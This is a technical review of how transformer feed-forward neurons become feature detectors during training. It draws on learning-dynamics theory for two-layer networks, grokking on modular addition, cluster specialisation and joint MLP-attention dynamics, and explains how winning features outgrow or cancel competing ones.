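# How transformer feed-forward neurons learn features and suppress competing ones during training

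## Feed-forward neurons, features and the meanings of suppression

Feed-forward neurons are the hidden units in the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers (or MLPs, for multi-layer perceptrons), which process each position on its own. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) count 8d² weights in each feed-forward layer and 4d² in each attention layer, where d is the length of the vectors that pass between layers, so the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the total.

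Before training, a neuron's weights are random, and it responds a little to almost anything. After training, many neurons respond most strongly to something a person can name, such as a word or a topic. Training also determines what happens to the competing features a neuron doesn't learn, and researchers often call that outcome suppression. They have exact accounts of the process only for small networks with two layers of weights. For language models they mostly have measurements, taken after training or at checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

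### The neuron as a formula

A transformer keeps one vector for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and carries it through all the layers. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention and feed-forward layers have added so far:

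h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Each MLP term is itself a sum over neurons, so a researcher can pull out one neuron's contribution and study it alone. In the original, ungated design, a neuron first computes a single number, its activation:

a = σ(w_in · x + b)

It then adds the vector a · w_out to the residual stream. The input x is the residual stream at that token after a rescaling step called normalization. The vector w_in is the neuron's read vector. Its dot product with x is large when x points in a similar direction, so w_in determines which inputs make the neuron fire. The bias b shifts the threshold. The activation function σ is usually ReLU or a smooth variant of it. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vector w_out is the neuron's write vector, which is scaled by the activation a. A layer usually has 4d neurons, according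 to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Each neuron has one read vector and one write vector, both of length d, which gives the 8d² weights above.

Geva and colleagues found a neuron in a 16-layer language model that illustrates what the two vectors do. It fires on text such as "when bees and wasps resemble", and its write vector most strongly promotes the token "each". "Each" was the next word in 68% of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most strongly.

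Most current models use a gated neuron instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed the common version, SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models built with it. A gated neuron has two read vectors, w_gate and w_up, and multiplies what they yield:

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) (w_up · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

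As before, the neuron adds a · w_out to the residual stream. SiLU (also known as Swish) is close to ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28. A ReLU neuron can only add its write vector or do nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, because w_up · x can be positive or negative. There are four cases.

| w_gate · x | w_up · x | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
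|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, can be large | adds w_out |
| positive | negative | negative, can be large | subtracts w_out |
| negative | positive | negative, usually small | subtracts a little of w_out |
| negative | negative | positive, usually small | adds a little of w_out |

Small cases can matter too. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, describe a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. Its write vector points towards the token "again", and both of its read vectors point away from it. The gate product was positive and the other negative on 67.7% of tokens, so the neuron subtracted "again", although one would expect from the weights alone that the two products would usually share a sign. The case where both products were negative, which covered 17.34% of tokens, was the easiest to interpret. Its strongest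 activations came where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, such as after "once", and the neuron added to it. Someone who looked only at this neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed this.

### Features and how neurons represent them

A feature is a property of the input that a network can represent and use, such as "ends with the word *substitutes*" or "is about television". The field has no settled definition, however. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to one. Barez and colleagues use the word for a geometric structure in the network's activation space, such as a direction, that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. The difference between these usages matters more in language models than in small experiments, because someone who builds an artificial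 task knows its features in advance, while the features of a language model have to be hypothesized.

Specialization is the process by which a neuron's weights concentrate on one feature or a few related ones. It often stops short of one feature per neuron. A polysemantic neuron responds to several features that appear unrelated, and Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behavior for each of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may turn out to serve the same computation.

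One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Any further features must take directions that overlap slightly with the others, so when one feature is active, its neighbors appear faintly active too, an error called interference. However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored on two neurons, one each. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are still perpendicular.

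Individual neurons can be hard to interpret, so many researchers train a second model, called a learned dictionary, to re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations themselves, while a transcoder reproduces a layer's output from its input. The entries in either dictionary are estimates of the network's features. Shi and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual tests while splitting one of the network's features into several.

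The word "sparse" has two meanings in this literature. Activation sparsity means that only a small share of a network's neurons is active on any one token, as when a layer processes the word "resemble" with a few neurons while the rest output zero. Feature sparsity is a property of the data, where each feature is present in only a small share of inputs. For example, the feature "mentions a dog" is sparse because most sentences do not mention one. Feature sparsity does not guarantee activation sparsity, since a rare feature could still activate thousands of neurons when it appears.

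### Loss, gradient and weight decay

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that a weight fades unless the gradient keeps rebuilding it. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, one step is

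w ← w − η (∂L/∂w + λw)

Theorists often take the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, which turns training into a differential equation.

The gradient signal to a neuron depends on the remaining error, which is the difference between the target and the network's current output. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyzes a two-layer network with a squared-error loss. In that network, the signal to each hidden neuron is the remaining error projected onto that neuron's write vector, so the signal is zero where the output already matches the target.

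### Five things that "suppressing a feature" can mean

Several of the clearest examples come from modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 23, 20 + 5 gives 2. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on this task in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. A read vector in such a network has one entry for each of the 23 numbers. Any list of 23 entries is a constant plus a mixture of waves at 11 frequencies, and these frequencies are the features.

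"Suppression" can refer to any of the following.

1. A rival feature's weight inside a neuron stays small or shrinks. Each neuron in the networks of He and colleagues starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ends with one, because the winner's weight grows far faster than the others.
2. One neuron's learning removes the error signal that others would have followed. Tian proved for a family of arithmetic tasks that, once a two-layer network has learned some of the features, the gradient steers its neurons towards the missing ones.
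3. The unwanted outputs of several neurons cancel. A modular-addition neuron raises the score of the right answer and of some wrong ones, but when many neurons share a frequency and their waves are evenly shifted, most of the unwanted parts add up to zero.
4. A neuron stays silent on inputs it should ignore. A ReLU neuron that detects the word "substitutes" outputs exactly zero whenever w_in · x + b is negative, and then leaves the residual stream as it was.
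5. A neuron writes against a token or concept. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe "depletion neurons", which remove the direction they detect: such a neuron might fire when "review" is the likely next word and then make "review" less likely.

Competition inside a neuron and the loss of an error signal happen during training. Cancellation, silence and writing against a token happen whenever the trained network processes an input, although they depend on weights that training produced. The results on competition, lost error signals and cancellation come from two-layer networks trained on arithmetic, whereas researchers have measured silent neurons and depletion neurons directly in transformers.

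The different meanings of suppression are easy to confuse, and confusing them can lead to the opposite of the right conclusion. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of "review" has to be good at detecting when "review" is likely. The feature it detects won the competition inside that neuron, even though the neuron makes the word less likely in the output.

### Why theorists study two-layer networks

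In a full transformer, millions of neurons change at once and nobody has a complete list of the features. He and colleagues give the usual reason for starting smaller: on a simple task, one can analyze the learning process exactly and uncover mechanisms that may apply more widely. Their network computes

f(x, y) = Σ_m ξ_m σ(θ_m · (e_x + e_y))

where e_x is a list of zeros with a single one in the place of the number x. This has the same form as an ungated feed-forward layer, with θ_m as the read vector of neuron m and ξ_m as its write vector. The main experiments use 512 neurons and p = 23, so there are only 529 possible inputs, and the authors can follow every frequency in every neuron from the first step to the last.

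Attention is the most obvious part of a transformer that a two-layer network omits. The inputs to a two-layer network are fixed, but the input to a transformer neuron depends on other tokens and on earlier layers that are still learning. The direction that the neuron's read vector should match can therefore change during training.

Two-layer networks also lack a residual stream. Their hidden neurons contribute directly to the scores of the possible answers, and so affect the loss directly. In a transformer, a neuron's effect on the loss also depends on what later layers do with the vector it wrote. A later neuron can even subtract a direction that an earlier layer added.

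Normalization makes features affect one another, because the amount it rescales x depends on everything in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations because, for a fixed input, it acts roughly like a linear map and a single scaling factor. That is reasonable for analyzing a trained model, but during training the factor differs from token to token and shifts as the weights change, so a theorem without normalization does not automatically apply to a network that has it. Similarly, the results of He and colleagues do not automatically apply to gated networks, since their own networks use ReLU in most experiments and a squaring function in most of the theory.

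Depth is the only omission Tian tries to address. The argument assumes a restricted class of activation functions and starts from layers whose weights are still random. Under those conditions, a useful signal reaches the lowest layer, which learns first, and each higher layer starts learning once the layer below gives it meaningful input. Connections that skip layers, such as the residual stream, help by delivering a cleaner signal to the lowest layer. Tian does not analyze in detail what happens once several layers have learned something and begin to influence one another, leaving that for future work.

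## How the gradient turns a random neuron into a feature detector

Gradient descent makes a random neuron into a feature detector by turning its read vector towards a feature. Researchers have described this process exactly in two-layer networks. For transformers, they have a simplified theory that includes attention, and they have tested it a few times on real language models.

### The update of a single neuron

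Consider a network with one layer of neurons and a single number as its output. Each neuron computes σ(w · x), where w is its read vector, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight w_out, which is a write vector with only one entry. Let e be the remaining error, the target minus the output, and let the loss be ½e². With learning rate η, one example changes the read vector by

Δw = η · w_out · e · σ′(w · x) · x

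Apart from the learning rate, the update to the read vector is a product of four factors: the outgoing weight w_out, the remaining error e, the activation function's slope σ′, and the input. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Only the input is a vector, so the update can only move the read vector towards the current input or away from it. It moves towards the input when w_out and e have the same sign, because more activation would then reduce the error.

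Suppose a ReLU neuron starts with random weights of 0.3 and −0.1 on two features that never appear together. Its outgoing weight is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the remaining error is 1 each time. When the first feature appears with strength 1, w · x is 0.3 and the neuron is on, so its weight on that feature rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.05. When the second feature appears with strength 1, w · x is −0.1, so the neuron is off, the slope is zero, and the weight on that feature doesn't change. The neuron learns the first feature only because of its random starting weights.

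The result depends on whether the features appear together, the sign of the outgoing weight, and the activation function. If the two features appeared together, w · x would be 0.2 and both weights would rise by 0.05. If the outgoing weight were −0.5, the weight on the first feature would fall instead. If SiLU replaced ReLU, the slope at −0.1 would be about 0.45 rather than zero, so the weight on the second feature would rise by about 0.02.

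The formula carries over to a transformer with two changes. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream replaces the error e. This gradient and the write vector both have many entries, so their dot product replaces the product of w_out and e. In a gated neuron, the update to each read vector is also multiplied by the other's response: SiLU(w_gate · x) for w_up, and w_up · x for w_gate. If one read vector's response is close to zero, the other read vector barely moves.

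### Where the first useful signal comes from

At the start of training the write vectors are random, so the signal that reaches a neuron is noise. Tian explains how it becomes informative in a framework called Li₂, named after its three stages of lazy, independent and interactive learning. The framework addresses grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later. Its equations for the two-layer network use the following symbols:

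- X holds the inputs, with one row for each of the n training examples.
- W holds the read vectors, with one column for each of the K neurons.
- F = σ(XW) holds every neuron's activation on every example.
- V holds the write vectors, with one row per neuron, so the network's output is FV.
- Y holds the correct answers. Each row has a one in the place of the right answer and zeros in the places of the other M − 1.
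- A tilde, as in Ỹ or F̃, means that each column has had its average over the examples subtracted.

In the lazy stage, the hidden activations F barely change while the output layer learns to fit the training data with whatever random features they provide. A short time t after the start, each write vector has moved towards the answers on which its neuron happened to be more active than usual, so V ≈ tF̃ᵀỸ. The output is still close to zero, which means that the remaining error is close to Ỹ. The signal sent back to the hidden layer is the error multiplied by Vᵀ:

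G ≈ Ỹ(tF̃ᵀỸ)ᵀ = tỸỸᵀF̃

This equals tỸỸᵀF, because Ỹ is already centered. If all answers are equally common, the entry of ỸỸᵀ for two examples is 1 − 1/M when they share an answer and −1/M when they do not. Multiplying by F therefore compares a neuron's activation on examples that share an answer with its average activation. If a random neuron fires slightly more than usual on pairs of numbers whose sum is 5, the signal pushes its activation up on all of those pairs, so training amplifies a preference that began by chance.

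The signal then shrinks as the output layer fits the data. Without weight decay, and with enough random features to fit the training set exactly, the error and the signal both fall exponentially to zero. With weight decay of strength λ, the write vectors stay slightly too small for a perfect fit, so some error remains. For a wide network with random read vectors and inputs that are all about equally similar to one another, Tian shows that the signal settles at a small multiple of λỸỸᵀF, so weight decay acts as a learning rate for the hidden layer. Extra width weakens the signal, and in the limit of infinite width the hidden neurons learn no features.

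*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports that when the output layer and attention were trained together, the output layer learned first on five tasks, including the logical functions AND and OR. On a sixth task, it led only briefly. When the researchers trained attention first, it learned almost nothing on two of the tasks, and training the output layer afterwards could not make up for that. On AND, however, attention made progress even when trained first or alone. These experiments concern attention rather than feed-forward neurons, but they fit the idea that earlier parts of a network often need a partly trained output layer to learn from.

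### The energy that each neuron climbs

In the signal ỸỸᵀF, the column for one neuron depends only on that neuron's own activations. During the independent stage the neurons therefore learn separately, and they begin to influence one another only in the third stage. The read vector w of each neuron follows

dw/dt ∝ XᵀD ỸỸᵀσ(Xw)

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope σ′ for each example. The four factors of the single-neuron update are all here. X supplies the inputs, D records where the neuron is on, and ỸỸᵀσ(Xw) combines the error with the outgoing weights. Tian proves that this equation moves w straight uphill on an energy function:

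E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

The vector σ(Xw) lists the neuron's activations on all n examples. Multiplying it by Ỹᵀ gives M numbers, one per answer, which measure how far the neuron's activation on examples with that answer lies above or below its average over all examples. The energy E is half the sum of their squares, so it is high when the neuron's activation varies strongly with the answer. Because w could otherwise grow without limit, Tian fixes its length at 1 as a stand-in for weight decay. The features that neurons can learn are the local maxima of E, the directions of w from which no small change increases E.

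With a linear activation, σ(z) = z, the energy becomes ½wᵀ(XᵀỸỸᵀX)w. On the sphere of unit vectors, this quadratic function generally has a single maximum, counting w and −w as one, and every neuron would converge to it. In modular addition, a linear neuron would learn no features. Each number occurs equally often with every answer, so any weighted sum of the inputs has the same average for every answer, and the energy is zero everywhere. Squaring the sum fixes this because the square includes the product of the neuron's weights on the two numbers, which depends on the pair.

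Tian finds all the peaks for the squaring function and a complete set of examples. In modular addition with an odd modulus M, each peak is a wave of a single frequency, and all peaks have the same energy, M/16. Peaks for different frequencies are disconnected, so a neuron's random starting weights determine which peak it reaches. This resembles the competition between frequencies that He and colleagues describe. A later paper, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), uses the same energy function for the feature-learning stage of grokking.

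The peaks also depend on the training data. Tian proves that a random sample of roughly M log M of the M² possible pairs is enough to preserve them. With too little data, the landscape can have other, possibly higher peaks where neurons memorize particular examples. With modulus 127 and 20% of the pairs, networks trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned waves that generalized. At 0.005, the network reached solutions with much higher energy that failed on new pairs, which is possible because energy measures only how informative a neuron is about the training answers.

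### The experiment with modulus 71

Tian tested this account on addition modulo 71, using networks with 2,048 neurons. The networks trained on 2,016 of the 5,041 possible pairs, with a weight decay of either 0.0002 or zero, and Tian averaged the results over 15 runs. Only the networks with weight decay grokked. The output weights changed most at first, followed by the hidden weights, as the theory predicts. Different neurons' activations also stayed nearly uncorrelated, which allows the neurons to learn independently.

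In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 runs per condition. Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 25 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the signal to the hidden layer peaked around epoch 50. Test accuracy passed 50% at a median of epoch 102 with weight decay, but never reached that level without it. Xu also varied the weight decay, with five runs at each setting and one long run at the weakest.

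| Weight decay | Epoch at which the network grokked |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,527 (one run) |
| 0.00005 | 312 |
| 0.0001 | 174 |
| 0.0002 | 101 |
| 0.0005 | 102 |

If weight decay sets the hidden layer's learning rate, five times as much weight decay should make grokking about five times faster. Grokking did speed up by about that much between the two weakest settings. Further increases helped less, and the last made no difference.

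Neurons don't need weight decay to learn features. The early signal tỸỸᵀF appears with or without it, but the hidden layer must learn enough from that signal before the output layer fits the data and the signal disappears. Tian points to earlier experiments in which networks grokked without weight decay, for example with a large initial learning rate or small initial weights. Tian's own networks learned features faster when the output weights started at exactly zero, which removes the initial noise from the signal.

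The theorem about the peaks covers activation functions such as squaring, which language models do not normally use. Xu's ReLU networks did grok on the same task, but they reached 99% test accuracy at a median of epoch 530, compared with about epoch 140 for squaring. Tian's analysis of the peaks also relies on the symmetry of arithmetic tasks and does not predict how long moving from one stage to the next takes.

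Feature learning does not always involve a long delay either. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a separate theory in which a network can also overfit first and learn features later. The paper tests whether a GELU neuron (GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU) can recover a hidden direction from the size, but not the sign, of each input's projection onto it. With 5 training examples per input dimension, the neuron never found the direction. With 15, it found the direction after a delay, and with 50 it learned quickly, with almost no gap between training and test performance.

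### How random neurons settle on different clusters

Modular addition is unusually symmetric, which leaves open whether random neurons also specialize on less orderly data. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that fall into K clusters. Each cluster has a mean μ, around which its inputs lie, and its own predictive direction v. The target depends only on how far an input extends along its cluster's v. The network never receives cluster labels, so it has to learn both which cluster an input belongs to and which direction matters there.

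Their theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow on unlimited data. The cluster means and predictive directions are all perpendicular to one another, and the target is a fixed cubic function of the input's extent along v. The read vectors start in random directions with a very small length ε, and the outgoing weights start at zero. Under these conditions, with probability 1, every neuron's read vector turns towards the plane spanned by the mean and predictive direction of a single cluster, and it gets arbitrarily close to that plane if ε is small enough. A neuron's starting direction alone determines which cluster it settles on, and each cluster is equally likely. With 25 clusters, 196 neurons are enough to cover all of them with at least 99% probability.

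The proof starts from the small initial weights. While they remain small, the network's output is close to zero and the remaining error is almost the whole target, whatever the other neurons do. Each neuron's outgoing weight takes the sign of the correlation between the neuron's activation and the target, and its read vector then turns in the direction that strengthens this correlation. The authors calculate the correlation for a read vector of length 1:

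C(w) = −(1 / (K√6)) Σ_c b_c φ(b_c) ρ_c³

Here b_c is the component of w along the mean of cluster c, ρ_c is its component along that cluster's predictive direction, and φ is the standard bell curve. The cube favors specialization. The squares of the components must add up to 1, so a vector that divides its predictive part equally between two clusters has components of about 0.71. Their cubes add up to about 0.71, compared with 1 for a single cluster. Any balance between clusters is unstable, and a neuron that starts at random almost never settles there. At the stable solutions, the read vector has a component of about 0.46 along the mean and 0.89 along the predictive direction, ignoring signs. The last step of the proof shows that interactions between neurons are too weak to change this early outcome.

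In both Tian's analysis and this theorem, the neurons learn independently because one neuron's progress hardly affects the signal that another receives. But Tian's output layer can fit the training data before the neurons specialize, whereas the neurons in this theorem turn towards their clusters while the network's output is still almost zero. The theorem does not cover later training, when the output grows and the neurons begin to share an error.

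Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained networks of 4,096 neurons on 500,000 examples from 25 clusters. They counted a neuron as active if it belonged to the smallest group of neurons that accounted for 99.9% of the total weight-based importance. They counted it as specialized if the cosine of the angle between its read vector and one cluster's plane was at least 0.9. For gated neurons, both read vectors had to match the same cluster. They then measured each specialized neuron's activation energy, which is its mean squared activation summed over the clusters, and checked whether more than half of it came from the neuron's own cluster. In the table, ReGLU is a gated neuron that uses ReLU instead of SiLU.

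| Activation | Active neurons | Specialized, share of active | Mostly active on own cluster, share of specialized | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 0.005 |

Essentially none of the same neurons met the 0.9 threshold when pointed in random directions, so the specialization came from training. Still, 84% of the active ReLU neurons had not specialized, although the theorem predicts that all of them will early in training. The experiments differ from the theorem's setting in several ways, including finite data, biases, a mixture of target functions and measurement after full training. The results do not show which of these is responsible. Specialized weights also did not guarantee selective firing, since more than half of the specialized GELU neurons drew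 most of their activation energy from other clusters. In a harder test with 50 clusters whose directions overlapped, 22% of active ReLU neurons specialized, and nearly all of those were mostly active on their own cluster. The networks studied include SwiGLU ones, but none are transformers.

### Adding attention to the equations

The theories of two-layer networks leave out attention. *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), short for the joint dynamics of MLP and attention, expresses the attention scores in terms of the neurons' weights, so that one set of equations describes how both learn.

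In their model, a neuron's input is a sum of the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of the tokens in the context, plus the embedding of the current token, which arrives through the residual connection. Token l enters the sum with strength proportional to x_l · exp(z_l), where x_l is its frequency in the context and z_l is its attention score. Let r_kl be neuron k's weight on token l. Gradient descent changes r_kl in proportion to the neuron's signal multiplied by the token's strength. A higher z_l affects neuron k only through r_kl, so the change in z_l is the change in r_kl multiplied by r_kl itself, summed over all neurons. If all these weights start at zero, integrating gives

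z_l = ½ Σ_k r_kl²

Attention to a token thus grows with the squares of the neurons' weights on it. This creates a feedback loop in which larger weights on a token lead attention to pass more of it on, which makes the weights grow faster still. Attention might lag behind other layers because the square of a small weight is much smaller than the weight itself. The formula is exact only when the total that normalizes the attention scores stays constant. For softmax attention, which transformers use, it needs an extra term and a further assumption.

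With a linear activation, the weight on the token with the strongest combination of frequency and relevance to the neuron's signal grows without limit, while the others level off. With a nonlinear activation, the neuron's weights approach a target pattern, and the larger components get close to their targets first. If the target weights are 0.9 and 0.1, then in the long run the larger weight will have covered about 99.9% of its distance by the time the smaller one has covered 99%. JoMA therefore predicts that attention first becomes sparse, concentrating on the tokens that most often accompany the current one, and later spreads out again.

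The derivation makes the strong assumption that the average signal from later layers stays constant during training, whereas in Li₂ that signal rises and then falls. It also assumes that the embeddings are fixed and perpendicular to one another. Real transformers learn their embeddings and usually have more tokens than embedding dimensions, so the embeddings cannot all be perpendicular. Finally, the model treats attention scores as free parameters, while a transformer computes them from the embeddings.

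The tests gave partial support. In small transformers trained on Wikipedia text, attention became sparse and then spread out in one-layer models and in the top layers of deeper ones, but this depended on the learning rate, and at high rates attention just became extremely sparse. The pattern was less clear in checkpoints of the OPT and Pythia language models. A related measure, which tracks how many directions the read vectors use, fell and then recovered in the top layers but only fell in the bottom layers.

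Later work supports the order of events that JoMA predicts for attention, but not its explanation in terms of the neurons' read vectors. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a one-layer transformer that learns its embeddings and has no feed-forward layer. Attention barely changes at first, while the embeddings and output weights align with how common each token is. Attention then concentrates on the most frequent token and later spreads out again. This cycle repeats as the model learns to distinguish rarer tokens, whereas JoMA predicts only one cycle. In this model, attention spreads out because the embeddings change, which JoMA rules out by holding them fixed. The paper also reports these cycles on two text datasets, WikiText and TinyStories.

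## How one feature wins inside a neuron, and how neurons cancel what is left

Researchers have studied competition inside a neuron most closely in networks trained on modular addition. In the two-layer networks of He and colleagues, the winning frequency in a neuron mostly outgrows the others rather than suppressing them. If the network trains on only some of the possible sums, weight decay also helps remove the losing frequencies. Some error remains even when the neurons' errors cancel as fully as they can, but it is too small to change the answer.

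### The task and its frequencies

He and colleagues trained their main network, with modulus 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, on all 529 pairs. They used AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. They report the same patterns for other moduli if the network is wide enough.

Written as sums of waves, the entries of a neuron's read vector θ and write vector ξ for the number j are

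θ[j] = α_0 + Σ_k α_k cos(ω_k j + φ_k)

ξ[j] = β_0 + Σ_k β_k cos(ω_k j + ψ_k)

Here k runs from 1 to 11 and ω_k = 2πk/23, so wave k completes k cycles as j goes once around the 23 numbers. The sizes α_k and β_k measure how much of each frequency the two vectors contain, and the phases φ_k and ψ_k measure how far each wave is shifted. After training, each neuron had the same dominant frequency in both vectors, and the neurons' dominant frequencies included all 11.

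The phases of the two vectors also matched, with ψ equal to 2φ. The reason is easiest to see in a neuron that squares its input instead of applying ReLU. If its read vector is a single wave of size 1, its activation is

(cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ))² = 2 cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · (1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ))

The last cosine is a wave in the sum x + y with phase 2φ. When the sum is near the peak of that wave, a write vector with the same phase raises the scores of answers that are also near the peak. The misalignment, D = 2φ − ψ, is zero when the two phases match.

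### Why a small lead becomes a large one

To explain how one frequency takes over, He and colleagues analyze gradient flow for squaring neurons that start with very small weights and train on every pair. While the weights are small, the network gives each answer a probability of about 1/23 whatever the input, and each neuron learns almost independently of the others, as in the theorem on clusters.

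The frequencies inside a neuron do not affect one another either. The gradient contains products of waves with different frequencies, but these add up to zero over the full table of pairs. Each frequency k therefore follows its own three equations, in which p is the modulus and a prime marks a rate of change:

α′ = 2p αβ cos D

β′ = p α² cos D

D′ = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

The first two equations are the single-neuron update from the previous section, written for waves. The outgoing weight β multiplies the growth of the read vector, and the growth of the write vector depends on the activation, which is proportional to α² for a squaring neuron. Both sizes grow fastest when the misalignment D is zero and half as fast when it is 60 degrees, and they shrink when it is beyond 90 degrees. In the third equation, D moves towards zero, and it moves faster when the weights are larger, so growth and alignment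 reinforce each other.

A simplified race shows what this does to a small lead. The equations keep α² − 2β² constant, so one can choose starting sizes for which α² = 2β² throughout. With D = 0 and the constants dropped, both sizes then follow

a′ = a², which gives a(t) = 1 / (1/a(0) − t)

Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start at 0.02 and 0.01.

| Time | Larger component | Smaller component | Ratio |
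|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 3 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 6 |
| 45 | 0.200 | 0.018 | 11 |
| 49 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 51 |

A twofold lead becomes elevenfold by time 45 because a component that is twice as large grows four times as fast. If growth were proportional to size, so that a′ = a, both components would grow by the same factor and the lead would stay twofold.

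The smaller component also grew, from 0.010 to about 0.018 at time 45. It lost because the neuron's output came to depend almost entirely on the other frequency, not because anything pushed its weight down.

The solution to the simplified equation would reach infinity at time 50, but a real network stops following the equation before then. Once its outputs begin to favor correct answers, the remaining error shrinks, growth slows, and the neurons start to affect one another.

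### Which frequency wins

A frequency's starting size and alignment both affect whether it wins. He and colleagues prove that when all frequencies in a neuron start at exactly the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with a probability that approaches 1 as the modulus p grows. The time it takes to dominate is at most roughly proportional to log p / (pκ), where κ is the starting size, so it takes longer when the initial weights are smaller.

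A badly aligned frequency loses mainly because its growth is delayed. If one frequency starts with a misalignment of 120 degrees and another with 60, the weights of the first shrink until its misalignment falls to 90 degrees. Its component in the write vector never drops below about 71% of its starting size. The weights then grow, returning to their starting size when the misalignment reaches 60 degrees. From then on, the first frequency follows the path that the second began at time zero, but the second is already ahead.

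The theorem does not cover frequencies that start at different sizes, as they do under ordinary random initialization. The evidence that a larger starting size helps in that case is experimental. Across a range of starting sizes and misalignments, frequencies that started larger or better aligned were larger after 10,000 steps. The paper compares the process to a lottery in which each frequency draws its ticket at initialization.

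The proof also uses idealized equations that ignore the error from treating the output as uniform. A separate theorem includes this error, but it assumes that each neuron starts with only one frequency, and it covers only the period when the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The evidence for the complete path from a random mixture to a single frequency therefore comes partly from experiments. These mostly used AdamW, which rescales its steps in a way the equations do not describe.

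*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, closes part of this gap. It studies squaring neurons whose vectors keep a fixed length while they learn their features. The task can be any finite group operation, such as modular addition or doing one card shuffle after another. In a general group, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. The paper proves that with random initialization, every neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, which for modular addition is the same wave). When the order of the two inputs does not matter, as in addition, the initially dominant representation wins and the others shrink exponentially. Because the vectors' length is fixed, one representation can grow only if others shrink.

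### What changes with ReLU

Squaring makes the equations simple, but He and colleagues found that it often makes training unstable. A few neurons with well-aligned phases grow so fast that they dominate the output, and the rest barely develop. In their experiments, ReLU avoided this problem and reliably produced single-frequency neurons, but it does not keep the frequencies fully separate.

When each ReLU neuron started with a single frequency k, small components appeared at multiples of k. After 30,000 steps, a neuron that started with frequency 1 had gained small components at frequencies 3 and 5 in its read vector and at 2 and 3 in its write vector. A calculation in the limit of a large modulus shows that the gradient's push towards r times the original frequency falls off roughly as 1/r², and that the read vector receives this push only at odd multiples. The calculation assumes that the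 neuron already has one frequency, so it helps to explain why the pattern persists but does not prove that a random ReLU neuron will reach it.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) constructs starting weights from which a lone ReLU neuron, trained without weight decay, never settles on one frequency. The neuron is active on only one pair of numbers, and its write vector lowers the correct answer's score for that pair. Gradient descent therefore reduces the neuron's activation until it switches off and receives no further gradient. What remains of its weights is spread equally over all frequencies, so with modulus 23 each frequency would hold one eleventh of the total. In a second construction, the neuron stays active but memorizes a single pair, and its weights are again spread equally over all frequencies.

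Memana proves that random Gaussian weights produce such failures with a probability above zero, which rules out a theorem that every initially active ReLU neuron ends with one frequency. The probability may be tiny, because the constructions need a neuron that starts active on only one of the p² pairs. The result also concerns an isolated neuron, so it does not conflict with the pattern He and colleagues observed in networks of 512 neurons.

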